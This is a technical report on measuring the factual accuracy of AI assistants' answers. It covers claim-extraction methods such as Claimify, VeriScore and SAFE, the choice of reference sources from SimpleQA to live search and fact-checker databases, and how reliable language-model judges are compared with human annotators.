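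In the **disambiguation** stage, the model checks whether a sentence has more than one possible reading. It may be unclear what a word refers to, as in "They will update the policy next year," or the grammar may be unclear. In one example, John emphasized the support he had from executives, "highlighting the importance of mentorship." John could have spoken about mentorship, or the writer could have added that interpretation. The model then judges whether a group of readers would probably agree on one meaning, given the question and the surrounding text. If so, it rewrites the sentence to make that meaning explicit. Otherwise Claimify drops the whole sentence, including any clear parts.

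In the **decomposition** stage, the model splits what is left into claims that stand alone. It puts anything it inferred from the context in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]." The brackets show an evaluator which words the answer didn't contain.

Dropping ambiguous sentences means the judge doesn't have to guess what they mean, but it also leaves more of a vague answer unchecked, so an evaluator should report how many sentences Claimify dropped.

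Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with VeriScore, SAFE and DnD, a method that splits and rewrites in a single prompt. They used 396 answers that Microsoft Copilot had written from web search results, which closely resemble the answers that evaluators of search-grounded models work with. GPT-4o extracted the claims for all four methods. It also broke each sentence into details, labelled each detail as verifiable or not, and checked which details the claims had captured.

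| Method | Claims that follow from the answer | Verifiable details captured | Unverifiable details left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |

VeriScore almost never extracted opinions, but it missed 44% of the verifiable details, so any errors in those details would go unchecked. SAFE and DnD missed fewer details but let more opinions through. In the test of whether claims follow from the answer, VeriScore contributed 7,420 claims and DnD contributed 27,717. Claimify best balanced capturing verifiable details with excluding opinions, although its developers designed the test and used the same model for extraction and most of the scoring. They reviewed 80 sentences by hand and agreed with 97% of GPT-4o's decisions about what the claims had captured.

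### Where extraction goes wrong

Extraction can turn a reported opinion into a factual claim by dropping who said it. For example, an extractor may keep the sentence "Critics say the tower is a waste of money" because what critics have said is checkable, but then shorten it to "The tower is a waste of money." The judge then checks the opinion as if it were a fact. It might find an article that agrees and mark the claim correct, or find nothing and mark it wrong, but neither verdict is about what the answer said. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, try to prevent this by having the model list the relations in a sentence before splitting it, including who said something, what caused what, comparisons and negations.

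**Losing a date or a condition** can make a true statement false. "In 2021 the tower was 324 metres tall" is true, but "The tower is 324 metres tall" is not. Conditions are as easy to lose as dates. For example, "The top floor closes in high winds" can become "The top floor closes." Tran and colleagues require keeping every name and date because dropping one can reverse a verdict. But their rule wouldn't protect "in high winds", which contains no name, date or number.

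An extracted claim can look complete but lack the context needed to check it. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles, in which the host's free-market views clashed with John Smith's support for government regulations. An extractor might reduce this to "John Smith supports government regulations." A judge could then find that Smith opposes regulation of health care and mark the claim false, although the original sentence was true. Another of their examples describes someone called Miller as the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies. If an extractor shortens this to "Miller has been described as an architect", a judge could mark it true based on a page about a different Miller who designs buildings.

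Rewriting can also correct an error in the answer, so that the check misses it. For example, Koechlin and Nouguier designed the tower, but an answer might say "Gustave Eiffel drew the first design himself." The model that extracts the claims may use its background knowledge to change this to "Eiffel's company drew the first design," which is true. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a system that avoids this by copying claims word for word, but copied claims can contain unresolved pronouns and lack dates. Claimify's brackets are a reasonable compromise, since they add context without hiding the original wording.

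**Splitting too finely** produces trivial claims that are nearly always true, which makes an answer look more accurate than it is. Song and colleagues found that SAFE had split one sentence into four overlapping claims, from "Longwood House is a place" to a claim that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world. They also found the claim "3.2 is a number." Splitting also has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson split "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" into a claim about each state, then show that one could continue down to "California exists." For this reason, they don't score extractors on how small their claims are.

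The hardest errors to catch are those where each claim is true but together they imply something false. Take an answer that says "The tower opened in 1889. Leading artists then protested against it." An extractor would probably produce one claim about the opening and one about the protest, and both are true. But the protest came two years before the opening, so the word "then" makes the answer false. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) introduces a test made of texts that order true statements to imply a false story, and proposes a score that checks the order of events as well as each fact.

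Something similar can happen when the judge gathers evidence. Suppose the claim is that a certain minister opened a bridge in Lyon in 2019. One page reports that the minister opened a bridge, and another that a bridge opened in Lyon in 2019. Every part of the claim has support, but the pages may be about different bridges. *The Warrant Gap* (Dey and Collomosse, 2026) calls this patchwork aggregation.

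### How often it goes wrong

In human checks, current models appear to extract claims very reliably. Two members of Bouchard's team checked 410 claims that Gemini 2.5 Flash had extracted from 15 responses. All but one (99.8%) were faithful to the response, 13 (3.2%) could not be understood on their own, and the model missed only three claims. The responses were biographies and lists of facts about subjects such as mountains and chemical elements, which are among the easiest texts to split into claims.

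*VetScore* (2026), a method for checking answers to veterinary questions, reports a higher rate of extraction faults on harder material. Its developers examined 120 randomly chosen segments and found faults in 11 (9%). Five had slight changes in meaning, three were not fully split, two had unresolved pronouns or similar references, and one produced uninformative claims. When the developers corrected these extractions and reran the checks, the scores of the affected segments changed by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 across all 120, so the faults had little effect on the overall score.

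Both checks relied on people noticing that something was wrong, but readers can easily miss lost context, as in "John Smith supports government regulations". Metropolitansky and Larson therefore measured how missing context affects the verdict. For each claim, they had a model write a second version with as much context as possible, searched the web separately for each version, and compared the verdicts. With Google as the search engine, the verdicts differed for 11.5% of Claimify's claims. For another 7.9%, both versions were supported, but the evidence for the original claim didn't support the fuller version, as with the two Millers.

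By this measure, lost context affects far more claims than the 3.2% in Bouchard's check suggests. Some of the difference must be noise, since two searches can return different pages even when the missing context is irrelevant. The four extractors also differed less on this test than on the test of captured details. Claimify had acceptable outcomes for 80.6% of its claims, and the others for about 78%.

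### Does splitting help the judge?

To calculate a claim error rate, an evaluator has to split the answer into claims to count. Hu, Long and Wang (2024) note in *Decomposition Dilemmas* that earlier studies disagree on whether splitting also makes the verdicts more accurate. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports almost no change when GPT-4 judged the parts of a claim instead of the whole, and mixed results for smaller specialised models. Since a claim typically had two to four parts, checking them separately took two to four times as long and cost correspondingly more.

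Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, argue that the results of checking a claim in parts depend on how well the evidence matches each part. They split 399 rumours from Twitter into 1,169 parts, and annotators marked the passages in news articles relevant to each. A model that judged the rumours whole had a macro-F1 of 0.564, on a measure of accuracy that gives each possible verdict equal weight and has a perfect score of 1. When the prompt listed the parts and repeated the same articles after each, the score was 0.587, an increase small enough to be chance. When each part came with its own passages, the score was 0.627.

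The improvement to 0.627 depended on the researchers also telling the model the correct verdict on every part. Without those verdicts, the matched passages gave 0.549, slightly worse than not splitting. When a model supplied the verdicts, the score was 0.596 with matched passages and only 0.434 with the repeated articles. This gives evaluators a reason to run a separate search for each claim rather than reuse one set of pages for the whole answer.

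The way a claim is split also affects how accurately it can be checked. Dey and Collomosse had small open models check claims by filling in fixed slots for who, what, when, where, why and how. This lowered accuracy in ten of twelve combinations of model and dataset, by as much as 27.6 percentage points. A slot such as "in 1921" means little without the rest of the claim. Having the model then check the evidence against the full claim recovered about half of the lost accuracy.

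Other researchers train the splitter to suit the judge. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) shows that judges often don't do best with the smallest possible claims, and trains a small program to decide how far to split them. Magomere and colleagues also train the model that writes the claims. They first train an 8-billion-parameter model on examples written by a 405-billion-parameter model, then reward it for correct formatting, for claims that lead the judge to the right verdict, and for meeting a checklist of qualities, such as keeping necessary qualifiers.

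Averaged over six tests, the trained model's claims led to a macro-F1 of 71.75%, compared with 69.76% for VeriScore's prompt and 65.51% for FActScore's. The trained model produced about 8 claims per text and FActScore about 23, so the extra claims required more checking without improving accuracy. Training improved the score only modestly. The same small model scored 69.17% with the new prompt and no training, and the 405-billion-parameter model scored 71.07%.

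The averages also don't show how poor the results were on long answers written from web searches. In one of the six tests, the task was to judge whether each Copilot answer was supported as a whole. Using the trained model's claims gave a balanced accuracy of 55.5%, where guessing would give 50%, and none of the other extractors did much better. The program that decides how far to split scored well on macro-F1 in this test, but it recognised only 8% of the unsupported answers. Length is probably part of the problem. The trained model extracted about 30 claims from each Copilot answer, and when that many verdicts are combined, a few mistakes by the judge can change the result for the whole answer.

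## What should a claim be checked against?

The same claim can get different verdicts from different sources. One of the four claims in the sample answer is "The Eiffel Tower is 330 metres tall". A judge using the 2021 guidebook will find 324 metres and mark the true claim wrong. A judge who searches the web will probably find both figures and have to choose between them. A judge with a reference answer from 2023 will mark the claim correct, and would still do so if another new antenna changed the height.

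### Fixed reference answers

The check that takes the least work compares an answer with one already verified. SimpleQA, the set of short questions that Oumi entered into Google, works this way. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI built it. One person wrote a question with a single answer that should not change over time, and linked to a page that supported the answer. A second person answered the question without seeing the first person's answer. OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers matched and the sources came from at least two websites, which left 4,326 questions.

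A third person then answered 1,000 of SimpleQA's questions, and the automatic grader marked 56 of the answers wrong. The team reviewed those 56 and found that 15 were right, seven were incomplete, and six contradicted the page the person had cited. The other 28 were due to faults in the test, so the team estimates that about 3% of SimpleQA is faulty. Some questions were ambiguous, such as one that didn't specify driving or flying distance. Others had two right answers. For example, John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was on show at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015. Reputable sources also disagreed, as Wikipedia and History.com do on when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve.

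SimpleQA's error rate of 3% matters more as the answers being tested get better. In Oumi's test, Google's AI Overviews got about 9% of the questions wrong, so up to a third of those mistakes could be faults in SimpleQA.

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cut the set down to 1,000 questions. It removed near-duplicates (119 questions were about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities), questions whose sources could not be reconciled, and some that every leading model could answer. It also gave numerical answers an acceptable range. Counts up to 50 must match exactly, numbers up to about 10,000 may be off by roughly 1%, and larger ones by roughly 5%. Under the old rule, an answer of 2,111,532 visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 was marked wrong because the reference answer was 2,111,578. On the same 1,073 questions, the ranges alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from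 56.5% to 58.4%.

If the reference height is 330 metres, a 1% margin allows answers from about 327 to 333, so the outdated 324 still fails. A 5% margin would allow it.

Even a clean reference answer covers only what the question asked for, and the grader for SimpleQA Verified is instructed to ignore any extra information that doesn't contradict the reference answer. The benchmark's questions are also easy to look up. Haas and colleagues report near-perfect scores once a model has search, and recommend the benchmark only for measuring factual recall without search.

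### An encyclopedia

Longer answers need a source that covers many facts at once. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, used Wikipedia. They wrote the source into the definition of their score:

f(y) = (number of claims in y that C supports) ÷ (number of claims in y)

Here y is an answer and C is the chosen source. A model's FActScore is the average of f over its answers, excluding refusals. The score measures whether C supports each claim, not whether the claim is true, because Min and colleagues hold that truthfulness should depend on a source that users trust. They also assume that the source doesn't contradict itself, so they chose biographies and avoided debated subjects.

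Freelancers checked biographies of 183 people against the English Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and Perplexity AI, the only one of the three with search, 71.5%. These systems are now only of historical interest, but Perplexity's errors show what this kind of check detects. It could have scored 100% by copying the right Wikipedia pages, so the team examined 30 of the claims that the freelancers had marked as unsupported:

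- Wikipedia contradicted 13 of them within a single sentence.
- Seven were facts that the team expected to find on the relevant pages, but they weren't there.
- Five were subjective, often because Perplexity had copied somebody's opinion from Wikipedia.
- Three were the freelancers' own mistakes.
- One was irrelevant, and in one case Wikipedia itself was inconsistent and wrong.

The seven missing facts are the hardest to judge. One claim was that the actress Julia Faye appeared in *Cleopatra* (1934), but neither her Wikipedia page nor the film's mentions it. Since Wikipedia usually lists an actor's notable films, the omission is fair evidence against the claim. Another claim was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charities. An encyclopedia could easily leave that out, so its absence is very weak evidence that the claim is false.

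### Live search

SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, replaced the encyclopedia with Google Search. Google DeepMind published it in 2024, and VeriScore later borrowed its approach to finding evidence. It works like this:

1. **Split the answer.** A language model breaks it into individual facts.
2. **Make each fact self-contained.** The model replaces pronouns and other vague references with what they refer to.
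3. **Test relevance.** The model drops facts that don't bear on the question.
4. **Search repeatedly.** For each remaining fact, the model writes a Google query, reads the results and uses them to write the next query.
5. **Give a verdict.** The model reasons over everything it has found and marks the fact as supported or not supported.

A checker may need more than one query to refute a claim such as "Gustave Eiffel himself drew the first design of the Eiffel Tower." A first query about who designed the tower might mostly return pages that name Eiffel, and a checker limited to that query might accept the claim. If one result mentions Maurice Koechlin, a second query about his part in the design can find the pages that refute the claim.

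*HalluLens* (2025), a set of tests for invented content, treats search as the right reference for accuracy against the latest information, because search results stay current. But those results also keep changing, so *HalluLens* requires a fixed source for its own test of whether an answer departs from what a model learned in training.

VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking* reports that SAFE's verdicts matched those of human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 facts. In a sample of 100 disagreements, the researchers found SAFE right in 76. SAFE also cost about a twentieth as much as the human annotators. The researchers called this performance superhuman. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of such claims, replied that the word might only mean "better than an underpaid crowd worker", and compared it to calling chess software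 from 1985 superhuman.

As Song and colleagues point out, DeepMind tested SAFE only on the FActScore biographies. The freelancers who had labelled those biographies had to use Wikipedia, while SAFE could search the whole web, so a true fact missing from Wikipedia would look like a human mistake. When two freelancers labelled the same biography, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the facts, depending on which model had written it. SAFE agreed with the freelancers on 72%, so some of the disagreement probably comes from the different sources rather than from careless labelling.

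*FactAlign* (2024) gives some evidence against this explanation. To save money, it ran SAFE's procedure with Wikipedia in place of Google. The two versions' counts per answer correlated at 0.93 for supported facts and 0.82 for unsupported facts. But two checkers can count the same number of errors and disagree about which facts are wrong, and the questions were not the FActScore biographies. SAFE with Google did beat hired annotators with Wikipedia, at a much lower price. It is still unknown how SAFE would compare with a professional fact-checker using the same search engine.

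### Excerpts and whole pages

The snippets in search results may be too short to confirm a true claim. VeriScore uses the claim itself as the query and gives the judge up to ten results, but not the pages behind them. Song and colleagues had three people judge 320 claims from this material alone. The results supported 176 claims (55%), contradicted nine (2.8%), and conflicted with each other on seven. The remaining 128 claims (40%) each had a part that the results neither confirmed nor refuted.

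VeriScore then combines everything except "supported" into one category, "unsupported". That category holds 45% of the claims, 16 times as many as the evidence contradicted, so reporting it as an error rate would be a serious mistake.

Claims that connect two things are especially hard to confirm from search snippets. A page might describe the artists' protest against the Eiffel Tower in one paragraph and give its date in another, and the snippet might show only one. In an example from Song and colleagues, a model claimed that Japanese people encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era, and no search result mentioned both the tigers and the era. Other claims, such as that Germany is keeping its competitive edge, summarise too much for any single sentence to confirm. Longer lists of results help only a little. The top result was informative for 36% of claims, and the last for 13%.

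An evaluator can give the judge whole pages instead of snippets, as in HalluHard, a benchmark of long conversations. The judge must then find the relevant passage in much more text. *SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar skill by giving models one useful document among many that looked relevant but weren't. With the useful document placed first, GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 24.0% with 12 distracting documents to 3.9% with 30, while GPT-4.1 mini's fell only from 32.7% to 29.5%. The larger GPT-4.1 answered just 48.0% of questions correctly even when given only the useful document. The questions were deliberately hard and newer models are better, but whole pages don't guarantee a correct verdict. A reasonable compromise is to use the snippets to choose a few pages and then read those in full.

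### When the judge reads the same faulty page

Checking an answer against its own citations, as Oumi did for part of its test, can't detect errors in the cited pages. The presence of a link is even weaker evidence of accuracy. Min and colleagues found citations on 36.0% of Perplexity's supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones.

A fresh search may not be an independent check, because the judge may find the same page that misled the assistant. Suppose that 10 of 100 claims are false, and that four of these come from a page near the top of the search results. A judge who uses similar search terms will probably find that page and accept all four. Even if the judge catches the other six, the measured error rate will be 6% instead of 10%. As assistants get better at reporting what they read, faulty pages will account for a larger share of the remaining errors, so a judge who reads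 the same pages will miss a larger share of the errors. Thomas Germain's hot-dog championship is an extreme case, since the only page about the event may be the one where he made it up.

Reference answers can contain errors from their sources. Wikipedia is one of the sources for about 3,500 of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. Where Wikipedia is wrong, graders may accept an answer that repeats the mistake and reject a correct answer based on another source. Requiring two websites as sources helps only if one didn't copy the other.

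People sometimes notice a bad source because it contradicts itself. Wikipedia's text said the film *Kick* won Sajid Nadiadwala "various debutant director awards", but a table on Wikipedia listed only one. Perplexity repeated the text, and the freelancer marked the claim as unsupported even though it matched Wikipedia's wording. A judge who saw only the matching sentence would have accepted the claim.

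Evaluators can reduce the problem by excluding the pages that the answer cites and obvious copies of them. They can also trace a claim to its origin. Ten travel sites that give the same height for a tower may all have taken it from one press release, in which case they count as one source.

### Conflicting and changing results

Some questions are hard because the search results conflict. Pham and colleagues collected 254 questions of this kind, which took six researchers eight months. Each question has one correct answer, but a Google search returns either a mix of right and wrong answers or no right answer at all.

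Search raised GPT-5's accuracy from 37.8% to 63.8% but halved DeepSeek-R1's, from 22.4% to 11.0%. DeepSeek-R1 gained slightly on facts that usually change within a year and lost heavily on facts that never change, where it had done better from memory. The two results are not strictly comparable, because GPT-5 used ChatGPT's own search, while the researchers pasted Google results into DeepSeek-R1's prompt. They also tested GPT-5 after publishing the questions, so it could have found the answers online.

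People also had trouble with these questions. Five researchers who had not written them tried 50, with unlimited use of Google and 15 minutes per question. They averaged 38.8%, and the best scored 64.0%. When they received five links per question, one of which contained the right answer, the average rose to 50.4%. These scores show that a human judge with a search engine can easily be wrong when the results conflict. They don't predict how often a judge would fail on ordinary claims, because the team picked these questions for their difficulty.

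The evaluator therefore needs a rule for conflicting evidence. Counting pages is a poor rule, since the wrong answer may have been copied more often. It is safer to give these claims a separate verdict, as Schlichtkrull and colleagues do, so that they count as neither correct nor wrong.

A judge can also be wrong because the facts changed after the answer was written. Alex Chriss was still PayPal's CEO in January 2026, so an answer from that month that named him was correct, but a judge who searched that December would probably mark it wrong. The evaluator has to record when the assistant wrote each answer and check what was true on that date. Pham and colleagues similarly note the year each of their reference answers last changed and when someone should review it.

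Two evaluators can also run the same query and get different pages. *FactSearch* (Fang and Mackenzie, 2026) lists time, location, request limits and search interface version among the causes. If a verdict changes between runs, it is therefore hard to tell whether the judge reasoned differently or saw different evidence.

Fang and Mackenzie's system gives the evaluator more control over the search, because the evaluator chooses the search engines and can keep the settings the same between runs. It runs SearXNG, an open-source program that combines results from several search engines, on the evaluator's own computer. A language model writes two queries for each claim, and SearXNG sends them to Brave, Qwant, DuckDuckGo, Mojeek and Startpage. The model then labels the claim factual or not factual. But the engines still search a changing web, and Fang and Mackenzie expect results to vary even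 when their system hasn't changed.

In a test on 50 answers, FactSearch with GPT-4 judged 91.1% of the claims correctly, compared with 84.1% for FacTool, an earlier system that used GPT-4 and Google. FacTool's figure comes from its 2023 paper, so GPT-4 and the web may both have changed between the two tests. For whole answers, the accuracies were 80% and 78%, a difference of one answer. These results are too little evidence to say that combining five search engines works better than using Google.

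When sources disagreed, FactSearch tended to label the claim as not factual. Fang and Mackenzie defend this as the safer mistake, which is reasonable for a tool that warns readers, but it would inflate the error rate in a measurement. Saving the retrieved pages with their dates would probably make the measurement easier to repeat, because another evaluator could judge the same evidence.

### Propaganda and weak pages

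Some web pages are written to deceive. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) chose 100 claims from fact-checkers' articles on health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local affairs. They put each claim to GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat in several wordings, some written as if by a user who wanted to check the claim and others as if by a user who believed it. Then they looked up the cited websites in a database of credibility ratings.

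| Assistant | Credible sources | Non-credible sources | Conversations that cited disinformation | Sources per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14% | 14 |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 15% | 20 |
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 3.5% | 6 |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 4% | 8 |

Even if only 2% of sources are non-credible, an assistant that cites 20 sources at a time has many chances to include a bad one. In answers about the war in Ukraine, the four assistants together cited about 130 disinformation sources, roughly three-quarters of which had ties to Russian propaganda outlets such as News Pravda. GPT-5's share of non-credible sources fell from 2.2% to 0.4% in its thinking mode.

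The ratings apply to whole websites, and an assistant can link to a propaganda site to rebut it. The figures therefore measure how often such sites appear in answers, not how often the answers are wrong. But a judge who searches the same web to check a claim may find the same sites.

Machine-written pages could cause the same problem without anyone intending it. If someone publishes a model's mistaken answer and a search engine lists the page, a judge may later find that page and treat it as confirmation of the answer.

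An evaluator who wants to screen pages before using them could start from *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which scores web pages from 1 to 5 on eight qualities: relevance, factual accuracy, neutrality, freshness, a named and accountable author, a transparent owner, the site's reputation, and a clear layout. The researchers scored 3,996 sources that 12 systems returned for 100 questions. GPT-5's sources scored highest overall and came first on six of the eight qualities. The search tool from Gensee, a company one of the researchers belongs to, came third overall.

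Not all eight qualities help in checking a claim. A clear layout makes a page pleasant to read, but propaganda can have one too. Freshness matters for the Eiffel Tower's height, which can change, but hardly at all for its opening date. The automatic scores are also rough. On 45 pages, the scoring model's ratings differed from those of two graduate students by an average of 0.37 points for factual accuracy and 0.91 for freshness. Its accuracy score also depends partly on whether the page cites sources, which a careful forgery could do.

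### Experts and curated evidence

Professional fact-checkers and subject experts can use evidence that a search engine may never find, such as archives, unpublished records and eyewitnesses. They can also recognise a weak source. Full Fact advises people to look beyond chatbots for credible primary sources and to compare several of them. But experts would probably cost more than the freelancers Min and colleagues hired, who were paid $4 to check each biography of 26 to 41 facts against Wikipedia.

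Human labels also contain mistakes, even in the datasets researchers use to test automatic judges. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) describes a way to find them with less human work. Four language models flag labels that look wrong or ambiguous, and people re-examine only those. The researchers corrected the wrong labels and moved the ambiguous examples into a separate set.

Evaluators can also reuse fact-checkers' work. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had rated between 2007 and 2024. The models had to reproduce PolitiFact's rating on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or answer that they lacked the information.

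The models scored a macro-F1 of between about 0.1 and 0.3 from memory alone. Models built for step-by-step reasoning gained 0.06 on average. Web search raised macro-F1 by 0.50 for GPT-4o and 0.35 for GPT-4o mini, but Google's Gemini models did worse with search. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave a link in only 14 replies, which suggests that it made little use of search.

The researchers then built a database of summaries of PolitiFact's articles and gave each model the few that best matched the claim. This curated evidence raised macro-F1 by 233% on average. GPT-4o reached 0.90, up from 0.27 according to *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, Stanford's summary of the study.

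Those gains overstate what curated evidence can do. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the right summary was among the six closest matches for 98% of claims, so a model could do well by finding the matching summary and copying the label. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the models' main limitation is access to the right information rather than reasoning. Using summaries without the verdicts would have tested that conclusion much better.

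Open search also did better than the average suggests. By the same figures, GPT-4o with search scored about 0.77, most of the way to the curated result. It linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim in 46% of its replies, so part of that score may also come from finding the published rating. Neither method would have a rating to find for a claim that no fact-checker has examined. The study still supports giving the judge reliable, preselected pages, at least where such pages exist.

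PolitiFact's ratings are imperfect reference answers because the choice between "Mostly true" and "Half true" depends partly on how much weight the fact-checker gives to missing context. A model whose rating is one step away from PolitiFact's may still have the facts right.

### Matching the source to the question

A workable rule is to ask what would show the claim to be wrong, and then find the closest record of it that the answer didn't rely on, as things stood on the date of the answer. For the sample answer, this leads to a different source for nearly every claim:

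| What the evaluator wants to know | What to check against |
|---|---|
| Did the tower open in 1889? | A reference answer or an encyclopedia, since the date is settled and well documented |
| Is it 330 metres tall? | The tower's operator, on a page that was current when the assistant wrote the answer |
| Did Eiffel draw the first design himself? | The patent and the work of historians, since popular pages often credit Eiffel alone |
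| Did leading artists protest in 1887? | A newspaper from that year, or a history that quotes one |
| Does a link back the sentence it follows? | The full text of the linked page, and nothing else |

The rule also applies to other claims. The closest source for a drug's maximum safe dose is official guidance or a pharmacist, even if many wellness blogs agree on another number. The closest source for the result of last night's election is the electoral authority, and an encyclopedia may be hours behind.

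Checking thousands of claims by hand is impractical, so a large evaluation can start with automatic search and send people the claims for which the evidence conflicts, is missing, or comes from a single origin. It should also send them a random sample of the claims that passed, because the judge will mark an error as correct if it relied on the same faulty page as the assistant.

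## How reliable is the judge?

A judge can reach the wrong verdict even when given the right page. In most large evaluations, the judge is a language model. It receives a claim, some evidence and a rule for what counts as correct, and returns a verdict, often with a short explanation. To test the judge, researchers have people judge some of the same claims and count how often the verdicts match.

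A judge misses an error when it passes a wrong claim, and raises a false alarm when it flags a correct one. In the sample answer, accepting Eiffel as the designer would be a missed error, and rejecting the height of 330 metres would be a false alarm. A judge that did both would report the correct error rate, one in four claims, despite getting two of the four verdicts wrong.

Evaluators need two numbers to see which mistakes a judge makes: the detection rate, which is the share of wrong claims that it flags, and the correct-pass rate, which is the share of correct claims that it passes. The share of matching verdicts combines the two kinds of mistake. Suppose that 5 of 100 claims are wrong. A judge that passes every claim gets 95 verdicts right, with a detection rate of 0% and a correct-pass rate of 100%. A judge that flags all five wrong claims but also ten correct ones gets only 90 verdicts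 right, although its detection rate is 100% and its correct-pass rate is about 89%. It also reports an error rate of 15% instead of 5%.

### A judge that reads whole pages

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, built a judge for assistants that have to cite a source for every factual claim. It works in five steps:

1. **Extract.** A model picks out the claims that name a source and describe what it contains.
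2. **Search.** A model writes a query, gets five results and decides whether they are enough. If not, it rewrites the query and tries again, up to five times in all.
3. **Fetch.** In each round, the system typically downloads the full text of up to two web pages and one PDF.
4. **Select passages.** Software splits the text into blocks and keeps those closest in meaning to the claim, up to about 1,500 words.
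5. **Judge.** GPT-5-mini gives one verdict on whether the reference exists as cited and another on whether it supports the content. If it can't decide, a model with its own web search takes over.

A claim fails if the verdict on either its reference or its content is negative. For example, one answer cited the SimpleQA paper for the statement that the benchmark's questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper exists, so the claim passed on the reference, but it failed on the content because the paper requires answers that don't change over time.

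The judge's instructions are strict. In the version for legal questions, a wrong year or page number is enough to fail a reference, and partial support counts as no support. The judge therefore assesses a claim's support by its citations, so it can fail a true claim because of a faulty reference.

To test the judge, two postgraduate students independently extracted and judged the claims in ten answers to research questions. This took about ten hours and produced roughly 120 claims. Fan and colleagues then compared the students' consensus with three automatic judges, including SAFE, which reads only search snippets.

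| Comparison | Agreement on the reference | Agreement on the content |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| An OpenAI model with web search with the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE with the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |

Ten answers are too few to rank these judges. The gap between HalluHard's judge and SAFE on content is six or seven claims, and the gap between HalluHard's judge and the OpenAI model is three or four. If the 120 claims were independent, an agreement of 87.9% would be compatible with a true figure from about 81% to 93%. The uncertainty is wider than that because claims from the same answer tend to be difficult for the same reasons. One answer about an obscure paper could account for most of a judge's mistakes. All ten answers also came from one subject area, and the agreement figures don't separate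 missed errors from false alarms.

Fan and colleagues also had a person review 100 of the judge's verdicts on legal claims. The reviewer agreed with 94% of the verdicts on references and 86% of those on content. This review is weaker evidence than the students' independent labels, since a reviewer who starts from the judge's verdict may be inclined to accept it.

The judge made both kinds of mistake on the legal claims. It raised a false alarm by rejecting a real court case because it couldn't confirm the page numbers. It also missed an error when it accepted a claim that a trademark ruling about the name "Fish-Fri" set out a general rule on puns and double meanings, since the ruling contains no such rule.

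### When the judge and the human disagree

Many disagreements in the HalluHard tests were about how closely a claim has to match its source. One answer advised asking struggling students questions such as "Can you draw a diagram?" and cited a 2006 book by Dweck on how people learn. HalluHard's judge rejected the claim because the book doesn't contain those questions. The OpenAI model and the students checking the claims accepted the questions as illustrations of Dweck's advice. But on other claims, one student wanted the source's own terms while the other accepted a paraphrase, so a clearer rule would probably raise agreement more than a better model would.

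Missing evidence explains other disagreements. In half of the cases where HalluHard's judge was right about the content and SAFE was wrong, SAFE's snippets didn't contain the relevant passage. This supports giving judges the full text, but the finding rests on only a few claims.

When a person and an automated grader disagree, the person is sometimes wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a grader with web access that looks for factual errors in answers to typical ChatGPT prompts. People independently assessed the claims the grader had extracted and agreed with its verdicts 75% of the time. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people had, which it took as a reason to trust the grader.

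OpenAI may well be right, since a person with limited time can easily accept a plausible claim. SAFE's developers reached a similar conclusion by the same method. But inspecting only the disagreements can't reveal errors that both the grader and the people missed. OpenAI was also checking its own grader, and the system card doesn't give the number of disagreements inspected or the share in which the grader was right. Disagreement on a quarter of claims is a lot when the error rate being measured may be 5% or 10%.

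OpenAI used a different procedure for two public sets of questions. Its o3 model listed the claims in each answer, then checked them in batches of ten with a browser and marked each one true, false or unsure. By this measure, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3. A bias towards its own answers would have made o3 look better, so such a bias can't explain the result.

### How far judges differ from one another

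Comparing judges with each other requires no human labels. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Jordanov (2026) gave 1,000 claims that users had submitted to Lenz, a fact-checking service, to five systems: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3 Pro with and without search, and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. Each had to label every claim "True", "Mostly True", "Misleading" or "False". The systems disagreed on 67% of the claims, and on 21% one system answered "True" and another "False". Jordanov runs Lenz, which stands to gain if people doubt that chatbots can check facts.

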